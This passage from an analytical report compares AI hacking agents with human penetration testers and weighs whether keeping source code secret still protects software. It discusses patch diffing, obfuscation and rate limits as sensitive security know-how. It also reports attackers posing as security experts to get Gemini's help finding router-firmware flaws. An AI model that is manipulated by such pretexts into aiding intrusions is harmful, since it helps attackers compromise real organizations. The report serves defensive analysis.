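The version with a mix of models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people, on a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten. Most of the other agents did badly. Claude Code refused the task, and OpenAI's Codex, also running GPT-5, beat only two people and stopped after less than 20 minutes.

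ARTEMIS's cost advantage was smaller than the hourly rates suggest. Ten professionals working ten hours at $60 an hour would cost $6,000, or $87 for each valid finding. ARTEMIS spent about $66 per valid finding with the mix of models and $30 with GPT-5. Those figures leave out the researcher who watched every run and could stop it at any time. If that person also cost $60 an hour, both versions would cost about $130 per valid finding, more than the professionals. A criminal wouldn't need to pay an observer to protect the target, but a company testing its own network might.

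*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports a far larger saving on hacking exercises. Its agent, CAI, cost $109 in total, compared with $17,218 for the equivalent human labor. On web exercises, CAI took 9 minutes and cost $1.78, while people took 8 hours and 41 minutes and cost $421. The human cost works out at about $48 an hour, so it was probably calculated by multiplying the human time by a wage. Any error in the human times would therefore distort both the time and cost comparisons. The figures also come from CAI's developers, who concede that it did not match people's strategic reasoning.

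Agents have an advantage in reach partly because they can work in parallel, as the university test shows. ARTEMIS could start a new agent whenever a scan turned up something interesting, and at times had eight working at once. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. An organization can also run many copies of an agent, while skilled testers are scarce. Forescout's 99 confirmed flaws in 90 hours, compared with nine months of manual analysis for a similar number, are also evidence of this advantage, as is XBOW's large number of bug bounty reports.

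The false alarms limit this advantage. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server had returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person with a browser would have noticed immediately.

The test was small, and the university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat on a live network with current models.

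An agent from the same period did well in a larger but less professional field. *Hack The Box* is a website where people practice breaking into machines, and during a season it releases new ones without published solutions. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that PentestGPT v2, running Claude Opus 4.1, competed from May to August 2025. It broke into 10 of 13 machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants, many of whom were presumably hobbyists. It solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the most difficult category.

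### What people still catch

On the university network, eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave them control of Windows machines through a remote-control device. ARTEMIS also found the device but had trouble with the graphical interface, so it looked up known flaws online, reported two minor configuration errors, and moved on. Good human testers were more likely to keep working on a promising target. The winning professional's findings earned 67 points for technical difficulty, compared with 41 for the better version of ARTEMIS.

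Working without a browser window also helped ARTEMIS once. Six of the professionals found a flaw in a server's management page. An older server had the same flaw, but modern browsers refused to open its page because the encryption was too outdated, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and exploited the flaw.

To find out what expert guidance adds, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints, in varying detail, about four flaws it had missed. It then found each flaw at least once, though it found one, an SQL injection flaw, only with the most detailed hint. The agent could evidently exploit these flaws but hadn't recognized where to look. Claroty's agent likewise did most of the work on the refrigeration controller but needed a researcher to redirect it.

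Flaws of logic and design, in which the code runs as written but breaks the system's own rules, are a harder problem. Forescout's system had more trouble with these than with memory errors. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), leading models are very good at noticing a built-in exception that contradicts the evident purpose of the code, but they struggle with the complicated rules about who may do what in a large company's software.

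The loyalty scheme shows why. Its flaw with negative numbers is obvious to anyone who knows that the numbers are points. But if the server lets a branch manager change the balances of customers at other branches, that could be a serious flaw or a deliberate convenience, and the code may not show which. A tester can ask the company, but an attacker's agent has to guess, and it has even less information to guess from without the source code.

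This is a difference of degree, because agents do find some logic flaws, such as the one Zhang and colleagues reported in Home Assistant.

There is no good direct comparison of AI and human experts on the hardest flaws that current models can find without source code. With source, AI has found flaws that experts missed, such as a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Forescout also used AI to find four unknown flaws in OpenNDS, open-source software for Wi-Fi login pages, including one in code that its analysts had already checked by hand. The closest equivalents for closed software are Anthropic's Windows and Android attacks, but no human experts searched the same components under the same conditions. The newest models may well have overtaken most professionals at finding flaws without source too, but the published studies don't test this.

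### What real attackers have done

Everything so far describes what AI can do when researchers or companies use it. There is much less evidence of what criminals and spies have done with it.

In May 2026, Google reported its first known case of attackers using a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to attack many organizations at once. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems. The programmer had written an unjustified exception into the check, the kind of contradiction that Google says models detect. The attackers still needed a valid username and password to use the exploit.

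Google expressed high confidence that the attackers used a model to find the flaw and to write much of the exploit's code. It had no record of their conversations with a model, and doesn't think they used its own, Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote much of the code, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw.

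The case also isn't an example of an attack without source code, because the tool is open source. The attack may never have worked. Google told the tool's maker, which released a fix, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the exploit.

Some attackers have at least tried using AI on software without its source code. Google saw a group it calls UNC2814 pose as a security expert to get Gemini's help finding flaws in router firmware. A suspected China-linked group used autonomous hacking agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google describes all three cases but does not report that any of them produced a new exploit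 for closed software.

Google can see how people use Gemini, and its investigators see some intrusions at other companies, but they can't see how attackers use downloadable models on their own computers. AISI estimates that such models are only four to seven months behind in hacking ability. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which the downloadable GLM 5.3 produced complete browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The lack of observed use is therefore only moderate evidence that attackers aren't using AI for this work.

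Public records don't yet show that AI has had a large effect on real attacks. Lbath and colleagues looked at vulnerabilities that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication. The median delay between publication and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no sign of shrinking. They found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents, although attackers have used them in confirmed incidents. In tests, however, models have turned published fixes into working exploits within hours.

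The difference may arise because attackers aren't using AI on a large scale, or because they are using it in ways that the records miss. Even before AI could help much, many attackers were also exploiting new flaws within days, so writing exploits faster may have made little difference to the median.

#### Are beginners doing experts' work?

The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warns that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Forescout says that the best models it tested no longer need complex prompts, which makes them accessible to inexperienced attackers. Both judgments are plausible, but neither is a measurement of what beginners achieve.

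Basque and colleagues measured how much AI assistants help people reverse engineer software. Each of their 48 participants worked on two programs, one of them with an assistant. The assistant nearly doubled how much novices understood per minute, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points, which put them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and the assistant's false claims about vulnerabilities sometimes misled them. The assistants were models such as GPT-4o, which only answered questions and explained or renamed parts of the code. A novice today could hand the whole task to an agent, so the gap between novices and experts may have narrowed further.

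Vulnerability records also suggest that more people can now find flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. But a first-time finder can be an experienced professional or a company, and only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder. The credited finders also reported flaws so that someone could fix them. The criminals in Google's case were established groups, and none of this evidence documents a beginner using AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw in closed software.

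## Does keeping source code secret still protect software?

Some organizations decided in 2026 that AI had made it too risky to publish their source code. Cal.com, which makes meeting-scheduling software, had been open source for five years when it announced in April that it would close the code of its main product. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, argued that anyone can now use AI to scan an open codebase for flaws, which makes publishing code "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company still offers an open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

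NHS England, which runs England's public health service, followed in May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes internal guidance requiring all code repositories to be private from May 11 unless the Engineering Board approves an exception. The guidance gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of the threat. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary, but it was still in force in November. Näder's *Public code does not stay public by itself* (2026), written for the Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, reports that about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organizations had disappeared from public view since May.

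### Anderson's case that openness makes no difference

Hiding source code makes flaws harder to find, both for attackers and for the people who would fix them. Anderson (2002) argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that in an ideal world the two effects cancel exactly.

The argument starts from a model of how testing makes software more reliable. Testers try random inputs and fix each bug as soon as they find it. If a fraction *ε* of inputs trigger a bug, the bug has about an e<sup>−*εt*</sup> chance of surviving *t* tests, so common bugs soon disappear and rare ones remain. After a lot of testing, the chance that the next test triggers any of the remaining bugs is roughly

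*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate.

This is a slow improvement, considering that each bug's chance of survival falls exponentially. The reason is that there are always rarer bugs waiting. Suppose a program has as many bugs that one input in a million triggers as bugs that one in ten million triggers, and so on down the scale. The number of bugs near a given *ε* is then proportional to 1/*ε*, and adding up their contributions gives

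*E* = ∫ *ε* × (*K*/*ε*) × e<sup>−*εt*</sup> d*ε* = *K*/*t*

where the integral runs over all values of *ε* from zero upward.

Now suppose that hiding the source makes each test *λ* times less productive. If only the attackers lack the source, their chance of finding a flaw with each test drops to *K*/(*λt*). But if the testers lacked it too, their *t* tests removed only as many bugs as *t*/*λ* tests with source would have. The attackers' chance is then

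*K* / (*λ* × *t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*

which is the same as if everyone had the source.

For example, suppose a program with *K* = 1 has had 10,000 hours of testing, and *λ* is 5. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software.

| Who has the source | Testing done, in hours with source | Attacker's average search |
|---|---|---|
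| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody | 2,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Only the testers | 10,000 | 50,000 hours |

The result holds only if a program has many independent bugs, testers find them at random, and the maker fixes each one immediately. Anderson didn't believe that real software meets these conditions. He used the model to show which departures from them give one side an advantage.

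### What changes when the owner has agents

A software company always tests some of its code with the source, as in the last row of the table. Anderson thought this hardly mattered. A few dozen employees might test a large product with the source, but tens of thousands of outside beta testers would then test the compiled program, and their work would soon outweigh the employees' earlier testing even if *λ* were 100.

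AI weakens this part of the argument, because a company can now run thousands of agents on its own source code. Suppose the owner spends *A* hours testing with source and well-meaning outsiders spend *B* hours. If the code is public, it gets *A* + *B* hours of testing, and with *K* = 1 that is also how long an attacker has to search on average. If the code is secret, the outsiders' work is worth only *B*/*λ* hours, but the attacker is also *λ* times slower. The search then takes

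*λ* × (*A* + *B*/*λ*) = *λA* + *B*

hours. Secrecy is better by (*λ* − 1) × *A* hours, unless publishing the code attracts at least that much extra testing. Forescout paid about six times as much to inspect binaries as source code. With a *λ* of 6, publication would have to attract five extra hours of outside testing for every hour the owner spends. The Linux kernel may well attract that much, but a small company's scheduling app probably doesn't.

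Outside testing also helps only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. Lbath and colleagues found that by November 2026, developers had fixed 5% of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had sent directly to open-source projects, and 25% of the 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first. Many of these reports were recent, so the shares will probably rise. Three vendors that scanned their own code, by contrast, shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate, which suggests that an hour of the owner's testing helps more than an hour of an outsider's.

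If the owner does no testing, *A* is zero and secrecy gains nothing in this model. That is a danger because a company that thinks nobody can see its flaws has less reason to look for them. When a product's maker goes out of business, *A* stops growing while attackers keep getting better models. Forescout found flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them. If the source were public, customers or volunteers could at least write their own fixes.

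#### Do both sides find the same flaws?

Anderson gives an extreme example of a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but there is a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Outside help makes little difference in such a program because nobody can fix enough bugs, but secrecy still lengthens the attacker's search.

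This example assumes that both sides search at random. If they use the same AI models, they probably find many of the same flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that, before language models, others rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. One case doesn't establish a rate, but it suggests that an owner who scans the code first with the best available model may remove many of the flaws that attackers would find.

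Secrecy can give defenders time for that first scan. The formula *K*/*t* applies only after long testing, and a much better model upsets the balance by making many old flaws easy to find at once. This is probably the best argument for closing code temporarily. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by Digital Health News, called NHS England's decision sensible as a temporary step, but expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow.

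Secrecy can fail suddenly if the owner doesn't use the time it provides. Anderson describes the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### The replies to Cal.com and NHS England

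Discourse answered Cal.com in the same month with *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source* (2026). More than 22,000 communities use the company's open-source forum software. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that the company had found by running GPT-5.4 on its own code for several days. Its scanning system examines the hundreds of components that handle web requests one at a time. An agent must then prove each suspected flaw with a test on a running copy of the software before a person reviews it. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at list prices, or around $50 on a subscription that the AI provider subsidizes.

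These results are good evidence for scanning your own code, but Cal.com could run the same scans in private, so the results are weak evidence for publishing it. Discourse's better argument is that hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches. The company also reports no sign in 13 years that public code has made its software less secure, although for most of that time attackers had no AI that could read code well.

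Discourse also points out that a web application sends much of its code to the user's browser, where anyone can read it. The most important checks, however, should run on the server. In David and Gervais's tests, agents had about a third fewer successes against small web services when all the source was hidden. Keeping such a service's code secret therefore gives it some protection, as long as attackers don't already have a copy.

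Cal.com is fairly well placed to benefit from keeping its code secret because, according to Pumfleet, its commercial code had already diverged from the public version, with major rewrites of how it handles logins and data. NHS England's existing code was already public, and Eden (2026), in *NHS goes to war against open source*, reports helping to back up every repository so that others could republish the code. Closing those repositories can protect code written after the backup, but hardly the code already copied.

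Eden, who used to lead open technology at the health service's digital unit, adds that most of the repositories hold things like data sets, guidance and research tools, which give an attacker little to exploit. Eden also claims that AI tools are "just as effective against closed-source" software, which goes too far. Some tests on binaries come close to supporting this, but the query-only results contradict it. In *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), FSFE campaigners correctly make the narrower point that attackers can still analyze running systems and binaries.

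Britain's Government Digital Service (2026) also disagreed with NHS England's approach. On May 14, in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, it advised public bodies to keep publishing code by default. It said anyone who wants to close a repository should state who the attacker is, how publication would help them, and how harm could realistically follow, and should review the decision periodically. The agency called the advantage attackers get from source code "usually incremental" compared with how many weaknesses a system has and how quickly its owner fixes them, but gave no measurements. Its claim fits the results for binaries better than those for services an attacker can only query.

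Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, report that NHS England acted after receiving vulnerability reports through Project Glasswing. They argue that closing code because of one powerful model can help only briefly, since downloadable models catch up within months. But a measure that makes all attackers spend more compute and effort becomes more useful as more of them get capable models. It loses its value only when searches become so easy that attackers no longer care about the extra work.

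#### When a higher price deters nobody

Suppose finding a flaw costs an attacker *c* dollars with source code and *λc* without it. Secrecy then deters only attackers who expect to gain between *c* and *λc*. If *λ* is six, a $10 search costs $60 without source code, and few people who would spend $10 to break into a company would refuse to spend $60. A $20,000 search costs $120,000, which would deter many criminals but not an intelligence agency.

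If AI makes searches ten times cheaper, the same secrecy still raises the price sixfold, from $2,000 to $12,000, but many more attackers can afford the search. However, no affordable search will find some flaws from outside. For example, making AI tokens cheaper barely helps a remote attacker who has to guess a long secret code.

A single leak of the source can also end that last kind of protection. The Government Digital Service therefore tells teams never to store passwords or keys in any repository, public or private.

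### Making each step harder

An owner who can't rely on secrecy has other ways to make an attack more expensive:

| Defense | What it makes harder | Evidence from tests with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Understanding a binary | Direct, with very different results for different models |
| Keeping logic on the server | Getting any code to read | Indirect, from tests that removed the source |
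| Rate limits and detection of probing | Searching a live service | Little, since major tests had no defenders blocking the agents |
| Less revealing errors | Learning a service's rules | Indirect, from tests where weak feedback limited agents |
| Memory-safe languages | Finding memory flaws, because there are fewer of them | None, but strong evidence from ordinary use |

In tests by Spence and colleagues, obfuscation slowed several strong models considerably but barely affected GPT-6 Astra. A company that relies on obfuscation today may therefore have to replace it when the next model comes out. Researchers have begun to design obfuscation specifically against language models. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) describes one such method, CodeCipher, which alters code so that a model can still complete or translate it but has more trouble recognizing its sensitive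 features. Earlier studies had not compared such methods broadly across models and programming languages.

Moving code to the server prevents attackers from obtaining the binary. This would hide the loyalty function's missing check, but a single request for minus 100 points would still expose the flaw. Keeping logic on the server therefore works best for flaws that attackers wouldn't find by trying unusual values.

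Rate limits also do little against a flaw that a single request reveals, but they can make a long search impractical. Trying a million command sequences takes 28 hours at ten per second, but almost 14 months at 100 per hour. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in just over four days, but that many accounts sending strange commands should be easier to notice than one.

A person or system still has to notice attacks. Lbath and colleagues cite one vendor that reports that 80% of its AI detection system's alarms were correct over 120 days of real use. In another test, an AI system for sorting alerts missed at least 40.4% of those caused by attacks. Neither AISI's Zero Energy test nor the university test by Lin and colleagues shows how well agents cope with defenders who respond.

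Vague error messages can raise the number of guesses an attacker needs from 60 to a million, but they also hinder honest developers. A reasonable compromise is to give detailed messages only in a separate test environment, though attackers may be able to sign up for that too.

#### Removing flaws instead of hiding them

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most code from reading or writing outside the memory it is supposed to use. This removes flaws instead of hiding them, so it works equally well at all three levels of access.

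Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defenses and rated it strong only for memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. These are shares of all vulnerabilities, so they don't show how much the number of memory errors fell. None of the sources behind the grades tested a defense against AI attackers, but even a very capable agent can't exploit a memory flaw that isn't there.

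Rust wouldn't fix the loyalty function, however, because Rust allows a program to subtract a negative number. The programmer would have to use a number type that can't be negative, or add the missing check.

Removing unnecessary code helps against all kinds of flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor that did this with OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The vendor used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that can be reached before logging in, which leaves less code for a remote attacker without an account to target.

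### What an update gives away

When the maker of a closed product fixes a flaw, it has to send customers a new binary, which attackers can compare with the old one. If the loyalty function ran on customers' machines, the difference in the decompiled code might look like this:

```diff
-  if (param_2 <= param_1) {
+  if (0 < param_2 && param_2 <= param_1) {
```

Without knowing what the function is for, an attacker can see that the new version rejects zero and negative numbers, and can then try them on a machine that hasn't been updated. A real update may change thousands of functions, most of them for reasons unrelated to the flaw, but agents can sort through these changes much faster than people. In tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, an agent triggered flaws far more often when it also had the fixed binary.

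Agents can also do this quickly. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours of starting. The downloadable model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. These demonstrations used software with public source code, so the same work on a closed product would probably take longer, but even if it took six times as long, a four-hour task would take one day.

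Few organizations update that fast. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of them, and manual updates took 41. If machines update at a steady rate and half are done after 27 days, about 97% are still vulnerable after the first day. Anderson mentions Eric Rescorla's argument that publishing a fix may do more harm than good if a program has many other flaws, because the fix makes updated copies only slightly harder to attack but makes the remaining copies trivial to attack.

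The argument for delaying a fix is weaker if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, which may be true when they use the same models as the defenders. In that case, delaying the fix leaves every customer exposed. Vendors do better to publish the fix, install it automatically, and assume that a capable attacker will understand it within hours.

Companies that run their software only on their own servers can avoid much of this problem, because they can update every copy at once and outsiders never get two binaries to compare. In open-source projects, however, a fix may appear in the public code before users can install it. Discourse, for example, can update all the forums it hosts within hours, but people who run the software on their own servers have to install the update themselves, and attackers can read the fix in the meantime.

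Faster updates don't help against attackers who know about a flaw before it is fixed. The security company Mandiant, cited by Lbath and colleagues, calculated that in 2018 and 2019 the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the gap was 5 days, and for 2025 Mandiant estimated that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Most of the decline came before language models could find vulnerabilities in real software. Against attacks that begin before a patch, an owner has to limit the damage an unknown flaw can do. Google's Chrome browser does this by running different websites in separate processes. After Chrome introduced this separation, reports of bugs that let one site bypass the barriers protecting another fell from nine to two in six months.
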